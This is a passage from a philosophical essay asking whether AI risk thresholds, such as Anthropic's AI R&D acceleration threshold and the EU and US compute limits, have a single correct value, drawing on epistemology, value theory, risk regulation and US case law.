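Whether vagueness returns at this stage depends on the regulator's aim. If it wants the threshold that minimizes total harm and cost, the answer can be exact even if the terms used to describe the problem are vague, just as a hill can have a single highest point without a sharp line where it begins. If the regulator only wants to keep risk "acceptable", the answer will be vague, because "acceptable" has borderline cases just as "significant" does. The vagueness argument is therefore a problem for people who think a threshold only has to be good enough. It is much less of a problem for people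 who think the right threshold is the best one, unless the harms and costs cannot be compared exactly.

### One body of evidence and several beliefs

Anthropic's threshold of twice the normal rate of progress is less vague than CB-1, but informed people disagree about whether the company has crossed it. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated for 11 weeks and estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. The true figure could therefore be above or below the threshold of two.

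Anthropic's own estimates were also close to the threshold. Its public report in August 2026 said the acceleration was below a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version of the report called an overall factor above two plausible, though Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed the threshold, but Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they had not.

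On 9 November Anthropic wrote that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The next day it announced in a financial filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about where the company's research is heading. Ajeya Cotra of METR read the evidence in November as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, as Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

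Some of these people were answering different questions, about different models or dates. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also describes much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted as having "multiple plausible interpretations". Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. The evidence may support one conclusion that some of them missed, or it may be consistent with more than one.

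Roger White's "Epistemic Permissiveness" (2005) defends the uniqueness thesis, that a given body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in any statement. Permissivists think that two people with the same evidence can reasonably reach different conclusions. The uniqueness thesis is about beliefs, so someone could accept it without accepting that AI safety thresholds have one correct value, or the reverse.

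Suppose two analysts see a test result that is six times as likely if a model is dangerous as if it is safe. Before the test, one put the chance of danger at 10 per cent and the other at 30 per cent. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating probabilities, each multiplies the odds of danger by six. The first analyst's odds go from 1:9 to 6:9, which is 40 per cent, and the second's go from 3:7 to 18:7, which is 72 per cent. Both calculations are correct, but if the company adds safeguards when danger is more likely than not, only the second analyst's estimate would lead it to add them. White has to say that at least one of the analysts started from the wrong probability, while a permissivist can accept both starting points.

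White mainly argues that permissivism makes careful reasoning pointless. Suppose a METR researcher knew that either conclusion about Anthropic was reasonable given the evidence. The researcher could then skip weighing the evidence and take a pill that implants one of the conclusions at random. If both beliefs are reasonable, this seems to lose nothing, yet most people would think it a serious mistake.

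Miriam Schoenfield replies in "Permission to Believe" (2014) that people assess evidence by standards, such as how much weight to give simple explanations, and that more than one set of standards can be reasonable. A researcher who trusts her own standards expects them to lead her to the truth more often than a random pill would, so she has a reason to weigh the evidence even if she accepts that a colleague with other standards could reasonably disagree.

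Thomas Kelly's "Evidence Can Be Permissive" (2014) draws on William James's observation that we have two aims, to believe what is true and to avoid believing what is false. Someone who cares more about avoiding error will wait for more evidence before believing something, and there may be no single correct balance between the two aims. Kelly also points out that White's thesis becomes more demanding when beliefs come in degrees. It is hard to accept that METR's evidence supports a 40 per cent chance and makes 41 per cent unreasonable.

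### From several beliefs to several thresholds

If permissivism is true of beliefs about risk, it can also make more than one capability threshold defensible. In the invented example of a hacking test, the threshold was a score of 70. If the same evidence also permits an analyst to believe that every risk is twice as high, the analyst will set the threshold at 60. Both values are then defensible, even though everyone agrees on how much risk to accept.

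Someone who believes in a hidden right value can accept all of this. Two detectives may reasonably suspect different people on the same evidence, but only one person committed the crime. Likewise, a developer may be able to defend either 60 or 70 as a threshold today, even though only one of them matches the real danger. If this reply is correct, permissivism affects which developers we can blame but does not change the right value.

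The reply works best for harms that happen often. Criminals send phishing messages in huge numbers, so the probability that one succeeds corresponds to a frequency that someone could count. A trillion-dollar disaster may happen once or never, so it is much less clear what would make 1 in 4,000 its true probability. Some philosophers think such events have objective chances, as a radioactive atom has a chance of decaying within an hour. Others think the probability only expresses how strongly the evidence supports expecting the event. If they are right and the evidence supports several degrees of belief, there is no single true probability to estimate. The formula would then have no one correct value of p, and the range claim would follow for rare disasters.

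### What expert disagreement can show

Experts disagree widely about AI risk, but much of this disagreement has a simpler explanation than permissivism. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events) for the yearly probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent. It rose to 1.5 per cent on the assumption that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving.

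Most of the experts did not expect a model to do this before 2030. Later testing indicated that OpenAI's o3 had already done it in April 2025. The experts did not know this, and by their own account it should have raised their estimates about fivefold. The same thing happened with the speed of AI research. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

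These cases are consistent with a single correct value that was unknown at the time, because new evidence exposed the errors. To support permissivism, the disagreement would have to persist among people who have the same evidence and reason about it well. The researchers who studied Anthropic's private data come closer to meeting that condition than survey respondents do, though their background knowledge may have differed. Mowshowitz, discussing Mythos 5.2, describes borderline decisions under Anthropic's policy as "a function of vibes". If he is right, disagreement about those decisions could come from careless weighing as easily as from evidence that permits several answers.

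### The standard of proof as a second threshold

A developer that has settled on a threshold of two still has to decide how sure it must be that the threshold has been reached before it acts. The required level of confidence is itself a threshold, and changing it can have the same effect as changing the number in the policy.

Suppose an estimate of the rate of progress is equally likely to be too high or too low, with a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is more than 1.25 times the estimate and the same chance that the estimate is more than 1.25 times the true rate. That is roughly as uncertain as METR's figure. The table shows the lowest estimate at which a developer with a threshold of two would act, for each level of confidence it might require.

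| Chance that the true rate is above two | Lowest estimate that leads to action |
|---|---|
| At least 10 per cent | 1.6 |
| At least 50 per cent | 2.0 |
| At least 90 per cent | 2.5 |

A developer that promises to act at two could behave as if its threshold were 1.6 or 2.5, and outsiders could not tell which from the promise alone. METR's estimate of 1.9 would lead to action only under the lower threshold.

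Companies seldom state how much confidence they require. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep a model on its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic therefore had to show that the model was safe, but the policy didn't define "sufficiently far". The commentary on *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* similarly finds it very unclear "what level of assurance would suffice" for OpenAI's safeguards against misuse.

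In February 2026, Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research to be very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* criticizes Anthropic's report for not adequately supporting this conclusion. An assessor can make that criticism without believing that the risk is high.

Developers can also become stricter by demanding more evidence. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes new safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI now also requires stronger evidence during training that a model behaves as intended, and it acknowledges that these requirements slow its releases.

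### How the cost of error affects the evidence required

In "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), Richard Rudner argued that nobody can choose a standard of proof on evidence alone. No amount of evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner thought how strong it needs to be should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

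The costs from the earlier safeguards example show how this works. A developer cannot tell whether its new model is dangerous, in which case safeguards produce a net saving of $1.8 billion a year, or harmless, in which case they waste $200 million. With q as the probability that the model is dangerous, safeguards are worth adding when

q × 1.8 > (1 − q) × 0.2

which means when q is above 0.1. The developer should act on a 10 per cent chance of danger. If a false alarm cost as much as a missed danger, the required probability would be 50 per cent.

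Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to others. METR came close to this when it published an estimate with an interval. But Rudner had anticipated the objection and replied that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted the hypothesis that the probability has that value.

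In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument by showing that scientists make choices that risk error long before they reach a conclusion, including when they select methods and describe their data. In research on dioxin, a toxic chemical, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers at different times and disagreed about how many showed tumours. Counting the borderline slides as showing tumours makes dioxin look more dangerous than leaving them out does.

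AI evaluations involve similar choices. The graders who put a team's work at 15 days without Mythos 5.2 had to use judgement, as the pathologists did. Results also depend on how hard testers try to bring out a model's abilities. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason in steps or taking the best of several attempts. It thought the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low, but such an omission makes a model look weaker, and therefore safer, than it is.

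There could still be one right standard of proof. In the example it is 10 per cent, and a developer that demands 90 per cent is making a serious mistake. Inductive risk supports the claim that a range of thresholds is defensible only if there is more than one defensible way to weigh the two errors against each other.

### Acting when a company cannot rule out a danger

Several companies have acted before they knew whether a model had crossed a threshold. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 protections* (2025) describes the stricter protections Anthropic applied when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that earlier models could significantly help people make weapons. It could no longer do so for this one, though it had not established that the model could provide such help. The protections made the model harder to steal and were meant to block only a very narrow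 set of requests. If they were unnecessary, ordinary users would therefore have been little affected, but if they were needed and missing, the model could have helped someone make a weapon. By Rudner's argument, a modest chance of danger was enough to justify the decision.

OpenAI made a similar decision about its model Astra on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking capabilities. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet new security requirements and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including during training. This precaution was more demanding, as Constantin reports that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power required. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that by 1 September the company had run more tests and believed that Astra met the Critical threshold. If OpenAI had waited for that conclusion,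 it would have worked with the model under weaker controls for another 25 days.

"Cannot rule out" is an incomplete standard. Taken literally, it would apply to almost any model, because no test excludes every possibility. A company that uses the phrase must have in mind some probability below which it considers a danger ruled out, even if it never states the number.

Uncertainty does not always lead to action. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. It released Fable 5.1, the general-use version of the model, with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. By contrast, the company has said that it is acting as though its models had crossed a threshold for significant help with chemical or biological weapons, according to a news report on the trading site Webull.

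These decisions may be consistent. Anthropic may have thought CB-2 was much less likely, or that the extra safeguards would hinder legitimate research more. But outsiders cannot check this without knowing what probability the company assigned to the danger and how it weighed the two kinds of mistake.

The threshold also depends on whose losses the developer counts. A developer pays for unnecessary safeguards itself, while most of the people harmed by a disaster would be outside the company. In the example above, safeguards prevent $2 billion of expected damage a year if the model is dangerous. A developer that would have to pay for only a tenth of that damage would save $200 million, which is what the safeguards cost, so it would have no financial reason to add them even if it were certain the model was dangerous.

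## Conflicting values and reasonable disagreement

A developer that ignores nine-tenths of the damage it might cause is making a mistake, which a regulator could correct by counting everyone's losses. People could still disagree about the threshold even if a regulator did this and everyone agreed on how likely each disaster is, how many people it would kill, what safeguards cost and what users lose because of them. Those facts don't determine how much each consequence matters.

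### Value judgements that remain when everyone agrees on the facts

Koessler and colleagues list three trade-offs that anyone setting a risk threshold has to make, including how to weigh harms against benefits. A model that speeds up drug research may also help people spread disinformation, and there is no obvious unit for measuring both. Shipping regulators tried to solve this problem by using aviation as a benchmark, because it has good statistics and an excellent safety record. They used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation produces for each death, then applied the same ratio to ships. This would be harder for AI because revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific advance. The method also assumes that aviation strikes the right balance, which is a value judgement.

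Regulators may also disagree about how much the cost of safeguards should count. One may allow a higher threshold when safeguards are expensive, while another may hold that developers must act above a certain level of risk, whatever the cost.

The remaining trade-off is how to handle uncertainty, which depends on how much worse a missed danger is than a false alarm. Koessler and colleagues recommend a larger margin of safety for severe or irreversible harms, but do not say how much larger.

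A regulator also has to consider who bears the risk and who gains from it. Two power plants might each cause an average of one death in a thousand years, but one spreads the risk over a city of a million people and the other concentrates it on a village of a hundred. The total risk is the same, but each villager faces 10,000 times the risk of each city dweller. US nuclear regulators deal with this by setting one limit for individuals within a mile of a plant and another for the population within 50 miles. AI risks have no such geographic boundary. A hacker can use a model to attack a hospital in a country where hardly anyone benefits from the model and nobody agreed to the risk.

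These judgements can change a threshold greatly. In the earlier example, the benefits of safeguards exceeded their cost when the yearly risk was above 1 in 4,000. Suppose a regulator counts harm to people who get no benefit three times as heavily as other harm, and a single huge disaster five times as heavily as the same damage spread over many small accidents. If both apply, the disaster counts fifteen times as much, and the threshold falls to 1 in 60,000.

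Someone who accepts the uniqueness claim can reply that each of these weights has a correct value, so a regulator that uses a different weight is mistaken. Philosophers who believe some options are incommensurable deny that a correct value always exists.

### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a regulator is choosing between two thresholds for when a developer must restrict what its model says about biology. Everyone agrees on the consequences, which are invented:

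- With the strict threshold, misuse causes 2 expected deaths a year, and 5,000 biologists lose features that they use in their research.
- With the lax threshold, misuse causes 5 expected deaths a year, and the biologists keep full access.

Many people would find neither option better overall. A small change to the example suggests that the two options are not equally good either. Suppose the developer can add a faster system for reporting misuse, which reduces expected deaths under the lax threshold from 5 to 4.9. The improved version is clearly better than the original lax option. If the original two options were equally good, the improved version would also be better than the strict option. But someone who could not choose before is unlikely to find it better just because it reduces expected deaths by a tenth of a death.

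If the strict and lax options had been equal, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other, just as adding a cent to one of two equal piles of money makes it the larger pile. The options are therefore not equal, and if neither is better, they are incommensurable.

This is the small-improvement argument, which *Value Incommensurability* (Andersson and Herlitz, 2022) describes as the most influential argument for incommensurability. The philosopher Joseph Raz used the same reasoning as a test in 1986, and held that two options that pass it cannot be compared at all.

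Chang (2002) argues in *The Possibility of Parity* that such options can still be comparable. Suppose the lax threshold gets worse, from 5 expected deaths a year to 6, then 7, and eventually 500. At 500 the strict threshold is clearly better, so the two are comparable. Chang thinks that a small change in one respect cannot make comparable options incomparable. If so, reversing the changes one at a time shows that the two were comparable at 5 deaths as well. Neither was better and they were not equal, so they must have stood in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being on a par. She acknowledges that this looks like a sorites argument, and critics have attacked it for that reason.

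Whether options are on a par or incomparable matters to a regulator that has to defend its choice. Chang, like many philosophers, thinks that people can justify choosing one option over another only if the two are comparable. If she is right, a regulator could defend either of two thresholds that are on a par, as the range claim requires, but could not justify choosing between incomparable ones.

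People who believe in a hidden right value can object to the first step of the small-improvement argument, because one option can be better than another without seeming so. If two unsurveyed mountains look equally high and climbers pile a metre of stones on one, someone who couldn't tell which was higher still can't, although one almost certainly is. A defender of incommensurability can answer that a survey would show which mountain is higher, whereas everyone in the threshold example already knows all the consequences. That is a good answer, but there could still be a fact about which threshold is better that nobody knows how to discover.

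Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2020), in *The Case for Comparability*, reject incommensurability altogether. They argue that if two things can be compared using a word such as "taller" or "better", one is always at least as tall or as good as the other, and that the same holds for every comparative. They claim that several patterns of inference that seem obviously valid would fail without this principle. Some of their arguments assume that anything good is better than anything that is not good, and Risberg and Carlsson (2024) defend incommensurability against those.

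### Broome's reply

John Broome thinks apparent incommensurability is vagueness in "better than". In *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997), he asks whether Salisbury Cathedral or Stonehenge is more impressive and concludes that the question has no determinate answer.

We can apply Broome's account to the biology example using Fine's idea that a vague word has several admissible sharpenings. Suppose each sharpening of "better" sets how many extra expected deaths a year are worth accepting to give the biologists full access. The lax threshold causes three more deaths than the strict one, so it is better if access is worth more than three deaths and worse if access is worth less. If any figure from 1 to 8 is admissible, the lax threshold is better on some sharpenings and worse on others. The table shows the results for different numbers of deaths under the lax threshold.

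| Expected deaths a year under the lax threshold | Lax is better if access is worth more than | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 0.5 deaths | Lax is definitely better |
| 4.9 | 2.9 deaths | No definite answer |
| 5 | 3 deaths | No definite answer |
| 9 | 7 deaths | No definite answer |
| 12 | 10 deaths | Strict is definitely better |

The vagueness account explains the small-improvement argument without a fourth relation. Going from 5 deaths to 4.9 makes the lax threshold better on a few more sharpenings, but not on all of them. The account is also compatible with the principle that Dorr and colleagues defend, because on every sharpening one threshold is at least as good as the other. Elson (2017) argues in *Incommensurability as vagueness* that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of incommensurability.

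In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Broome argues that permissibility comes in degrees. If he is right, there is still no single correct threshold in such a case, but the range claim needs revising because it gives every value in the range equal support. A lax threshold that causes 9 deaths is better than the strict one on far fewer sharpenings than a lax threshold that causes 5, so it would be harder to defend. Values near the edge of the range would have less support than values near the middle.

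Broome's view also makes it harder to excuse inconsistency. Suppose the regulator first chooses the strict threshold over the improved lax one. A year later the reporting system is no longer available, and the regulator switches to the ordinary lax threshold. It now accepts 5 expected deaths a year, although it could have given biologists the same access with 4.9.

If the options are incommensurable in Raz's or Chang's sense, each choice may have been permissible by itself, but on Broome's account the regulator has definitely made a mistake. If access is worth more than 2.9 deaths, the regulator should have chosen the improved lax threshold at the start. If access is worth less than 3 deaths, it should have kept the strict one. Every possible value for access meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of the choices was wrong, even if there is no fact about which.

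Chang accepts that a series of reasonable choices can leave someone worse off than necessary. In her contribution to the same collection, she argues that people need the freedom to change direction, for example by leaving one career for another and later returning to the first on worse terms. This defence is less convincing for a regulator, because other people bear the consequences when it changes its mind.

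She also denies that vagueness explains hard choices. If it is vague whether the actor Jason Statham is bald, we can settle the question by stipulating where baldness begins. But a regulator could not show that the lax threshold was better by stipulating that the biologists' access was worth four deaths a year. That dispute is not about the meaning of a word, and the families of people who might die could still ask why the figure was not two.

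Chang's objection casts doubt on Broome's explanation, but it does not support the view that only one threshold is right. Both philosophers can accept that the facts and values rule out some thresholds and leave a choice among others.

### Why careful people disagree

Incommensurability concerns how options compare, whatever people think of them. Two people can disagree about a threshold even if one of them is right, and John Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) explains how this can happen without either being careless or selfish. He calls the sources of such disagreement the burdens of judgment. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, and people who agree about which considerations are relevant may weigh them differently. Their concepts have borderline cases, and their experience affects how they assess evidence and values.

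An epidemiologist who has worked through a deadly outbreak may put great weight on preventing the next one. A doctor whose patients have a rare disease may put more weight on research that could cure it. Both can know the same facts about an AI model and reason about them in good faith, yet the epidemiologist prefers a strict threshold and the doctor a looser one. Each can see why the other's view is reasonable.

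Rawls's burdens of judgment explain why people find it hard to agree on an answer, but he did not conclude that neither side could be right. A question can be hard because the correct answer is difficult to find or because there is no single correct answer. We would therefore expect reasonable disagreement whether there is one correct threshold or several defensible ones, so it is weak evidence for either view.

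The way a disagreement about values ends sometimes suggests that one side was mistaken. When Donald Oken surveyed American doctors in 1961, about 90 per cent preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. In a similar survey published in 1979, 97 per cent preferred to tell them. Better treatments explain part of the change, but doctors today who think patients have a right to know would say that many of their predecessors were wrong, not that they had chosen another defensible policy. The range of opinion in 1961 was not enough to show that the question had no answer.

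As with disagreement about evidence, the case for several defensible thresholds would be stronger if the epidemiologist and the doctor still could not find a mistake in either view after sharing what they knew, agreeing on their terms and spending time in each other's jobs. It would not be conclusive, because both could have missed the same thing.

### Risk limits in aviation and nuclear power

Regulators of older technologies have had to choose numbers despite these disagreements. The US aviation limit on catastrophic failures, one in a billion per flight-hour, looks like a precise answer to how much risk is acceptable.

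Guidance from the European Union's aviation regulator explains where the figure comes from. In the past there was about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and faults in the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which gave a limit of one in ten million flight-hours for all such faults together. They then assumed that an aircraft has about 100 possible faults of this kind and divided the limit equally among them, arriving at one in a billion each. The guidance calls the assumption of 100 faults arbitrary. With 50 faults the limit for each would have been one in 500 million, and with 200, one in two billion.

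The aviation limit is exact, but nobody found it by calculating the best balance of risks and benefits. The precision of a limit is therefore poor evidence that its value is uniquely correct, though it doesn't follow that another number would have been just as good.

British nuclear regulation sets two thresholds for a member of the public's annual risk of death from a plant. Koessler and colleagues report that the risk is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between the two, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which means adding safety measures until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

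Suppose 1,000 people live near a plant, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of being killed by it in a given year, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 a year, and a new filter would halve it, preventing 0.005 deaths a year. If the filter cost £20,000 a year, that would be £4 million per death prevented. This is twice the benefit, which is hardly gross disproportion, so the operator should install it. If the filter cost £500,000 a year, that would be £100 million per death prevented, or fifty times the benefit, and the operator could reasonably refuse. At £100,000 a year, the cost would be ten times the benefit, and people could disagree about whether the disproportion was gross.

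The regulation allows a range of risk between the two limits. One plant can operate at a risk of 1 in 20,000 and another at 1 in 500,000, as long as both operators have done everything reasonably practicable to reduce the risk.

This gives the range claim some support, but less than it seems to. The band covers the levels of risk at which plants may operate, not where a regulator could defensibly set the limits. Someone who accepts the uniqueness claim can say that each limit, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, is either right or wrong. They can also say that ALARP gives one correct level for each plant, which varies because safety measures cost more at some plants than at others. On this interpretation, ALARP resembles the cost formula with extra weight on safety. It leaves a choice only because "grossly" is vague or because people can reasonably disagree about how much extra weight safety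 deserves.

The limits also vary between countries and industries. A survey cited by Koessler and colleagues includes limits on the yearly probability of accidents that kill 1,000 people. Under British limits for transporting dangerous substances, a probability of 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable and 1 in a million is acceptable. Under Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels, 1 in a billion is unacceptable and 1 in 100 billion is acceptable. The probability that is acceptable under the British limits is therefore 1,000 times the one that is unacceptable under the Swiss limits.

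The different benefits of transporting chemicals and operating a tunnel might justify some of this gap. They seem less likely to justify all of it, especially since Koessler and colleagues found that few regulators had systematically compared costs and benefits. If regulators mostly copied one another instead, some of the variation may depend on whom each happened to copy.

AI regulators may not be able to copy these limits. *Insights from the AI Action Summit*, which reports a 2025 discussion among experts from AI, aviation and nuclear power, notes that AI systems keep changing, have many uses and have caused few incidents to learn from. Some participants replied that nuclear power was also new when people began to discuss thresholds for it.

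### The cost of saving a year of life

Comparing what different safety measures cost per year of life saved can show whether thresholds vary because of values or mistakes. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published estimates for 587 ways of preventing early deaths in the United States. Some saved more money than they cost, while others cost over $10 billion per year of life saved. The median was $19,000 for medical interventions, $48,000 for preventing injuries and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

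Some of this variation could reflect defensible values. People may reasonably care more about a poison that a factory releases into their water than about an illness that nobody imposed on them. Controlling toxic substances can also prevent suffering and protect wildlife, benefits that aren't measured in years of life saved.

These reasons would have to be very strong to explain the difference. The median toxin control cost 147 times as much per year of life saved as the median medical intervention. Even if a year lost to pollution were ten times as bad as a year lost to disease, toxin control would still cost about fifteen times as much for the same benefit. An intervention costing $10 billion per year of life saved is more than 3,500 times as expensive as the median toxin control, so differences between types of danger cannot explain the most extreme cases.

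The study does not show that the government wasted money on this scale, because economists also analyse measures that nobody carries out. But if a government paid $2.8 million to save one year of life from toxic substances but refused to pay $48,000 to save a year by preventing injuries, moving the money would save about 58 years instead of one. Unless pollution deaths deserve that much more weight, the government could save more lives with the same money.

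This is the same kind of mistake as the regulator's switch between thresholds in Broome's puzzle. Suppose any figure from $50,000 to $500,000 is a defensible amount to spend on saving a year of life. A government could defend using either $50,000 or $500,000 for every danger, but it could not use $50,000 for car crashes and $500,000 for chemicals without a reason to treat the two differently.

Tengs and colleagues' results are therefore good evidence that not all variation is reasonable, but they do not show that there is one correct amount to spend. A government could remove the inconsistency by raising the lower figure, lowering the higher one, or both.

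AI companies can be inconsistent in the same way because they set separate thresholds for separate dangers. Suppose a company's threshold for hacking implies spending up to $5 million to prevent a death, while its threshold for biological weapons implies spending up to $500,000. Experts who review either threshold alone might find it reasonable. The company would still have to explain why preventing a death from a cyberattack on a hospital deserves ten times as much spending as preventing a death from an engineered virus.

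## What makes a threshold indefensible

A company that would spend ten times as much to prevent a death from hacking as to prevent one from an engineered virus is making a mistake, and outsiders can see this without knowing the right amount to spend. Other mistakes in thresholds are visible in the same way. A threshold is hard to defend unless it meets five conditions:

1. Its value serves a purpose that its proponents have stated.
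2. It fits the evidence.
3. No other available value is better on every count.
4. It treats like risks alike.
5. Its proponents would accept it without knowing whom it favours.

Purpose matters because the same number can suit one aim and defeat another. Suppose a novice can do serious damage with any model that scores at least 70 on a hacking test, and a government wants developers to notify it before their models reach that score. A notification threshold of 75 would come too late. Thresholds of 60 and 65 would both give some warning, and the choice between them depends on how much time the government needs. A threshold's proponents have to state its purpose in advance, because people can think up a purpose afterwards for almost any number.

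New evidence can make a defensible threshold indefensible. For example, a biology threshold that relied on the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of experts would have lost its support in April 2025, when OpenAI's o3 matched top virologists years before most of the surveyed experts expected. But if the evidence is consistent with several estimates of a risk, a threshold based on any of them can be defensible.

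An option is dominated if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. Once the faster reporting system in the earlier biology example is available, using the lax threshold without it is indefensible. Comparing cut-offs alone rarely shows that one is dominated, because moving a cut-off usually makes one kind of error less common and another more common.

Treating like risks alike requires a judgement about which risks are alike. A company may have a good reason to spend more on one danger than another, such as its greater effect on people who never agreed to the risk. The company then has to give that reason and apply it to every risk where it holds.

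The last condition is adapted from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971), in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own place in it. Suppose a developer has trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and argues for a compute threshold of 10^26. If it would have argued for a higher threshold had its model used 1.1 × 10^26, its argument is probably a rationalization. People who set aside their interests can still disagree, because some are more cautious than others, so several values may meet this condition.

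Someone who believes in one correct value can accept all five conditions and expect that, with enough evidence, only that value would meet them. A threshold could also meet all five and still be indefensible because of a sound objection that nobody has thought of yet.

### How American courts review a cut-off

Judges in the United States often have to decide whether a regulator's number is acceptable when the regulator could have chosen a slightly different one. In 1997 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited ozone in outdoor air to 0.08 parts per million. Companies and several states challenged the limit, arguing that ozone does some harm at any concentration above zero. If so, no limit above zero would make the air completely safe.

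The EPA chose 0.08 over 0.07 partly because it thought that the best-established effects below 0.08 were temporary and reversible, and that the more serious ones were less certain. Another reason was that 0.07 was close to the peak level of background ozone in some places.

The D.C. Circuit, in *American Trucking Associations, Inc. v. U.S. E.P.A* (1999), found that the EPA had considered reasonable factors in setting its ozone limit, but saw no principle for deriving a number from them. Less ozone is always safer, so the same reasoning could have supported any limit from zero to just below the concentrations in London's killer fog. The court compared the EPA to an official who has to pick "big guys" and promises to consider height and weight, but never says how tall or how heavy. According to the EPA (1999), the court held by two votes to one that the agency's reading of the Clean Air Act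 gave it lawmaking power that belongs to Congress. Judge David Tatel dissented, accusing his colleagues of ignoring half a century of Supreme Court decisions.

In *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to reverse that ruling. The Act requires the EPA to set limits "requisite to protect the public health", and Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in his opinion that "requisite" means neither lower nor higher than necessary. He also wrote that Congress need not supply a "determinate criterion" for how much pollution is too much, even though his definition sounds like it describes exactly one value. The Court had earlier upheld a law that let the Attorney General restrict drugs to avoid an "imminent hazard" but did not define how imminent the hazard had to be.

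The Supreme Court also held that the EPA may not consider the cost of compliance when it sets these limits. The EPA therefore couldn't defend 0.08 by showing that 0.07 would close factories. This is a strict version of the purpose condition, because the purpose Congress chose excludes a reason that would be good elsewhere.

*Whitman* held that Congress could leave the choice to the EPA, but did not decide whether the EPA had chosen well. The case went back to the D.C. Circuit, where Tatel's 2002 opinion upheld the ozone limit as neither arbitrary nor capricious. The EPA lowered the limit to 0.075 in 2008 and to 0.07, the figure it had once rejected, in 2015. The D.C. Circuit upheld both limits on health grounds too. The same court has therefore upheld three different limits, but the medical evidence grew in between, so this doesn't show that all three were defensible at once.

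The D.C. Circuit dealt more directly with the choice of a number in *WorldCom v. FCC* (2001). The Federal Communications Commission had decided to relax price controls on local telephone companies in cities with enough competition. For some services, one sign of enough competition was that rivals had installed equipment in 15 per cent of a company's switching offices. WorldCom and others objected that 15 per cent was too low. The court replied that an agency need not find the best threshold with "pinpoint precision". Its number has to fall within a "zone of reasonableness", and it has to explain how the number relates to the problem it is trying to solve.

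Later decisions have not overturned this approach. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what unclear laws mean. Judges still ask, however, whether an agency reasoned properly when it made a choice the law allows. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court rejected an argument that Congress must put a numerical cap on certain telephone fees.

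These cases are a useful model for excluding bad numbers without identifying the best one. They are weaker evidence that thresholds have a range of defensible values, because judges defer to agencies partly for practical reasons. A judge who believes there is one correct ozone limit may still think the EPA is more likely than a court to find it.

### The compute thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26

The European Union and the United States have chosen compute thresholds that differ by a factor of ten. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the European Commission. The law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk, so the developer must also test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can impose the same duties on a model that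 used less compute.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set 10^26 operations as the threshold above which developers had to report to the government. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same threshold. Developers above it must publish information about each new model and report critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a safety framework.

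Nobody has an exact count of the models above either threshold, because many developers no longer publish how much compute they use. The research group Epoch AI counted about 30 models above 10^25 in June 2025, and it projected around ten above 10^26 by 2026. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above the EU threshold by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above the American one.

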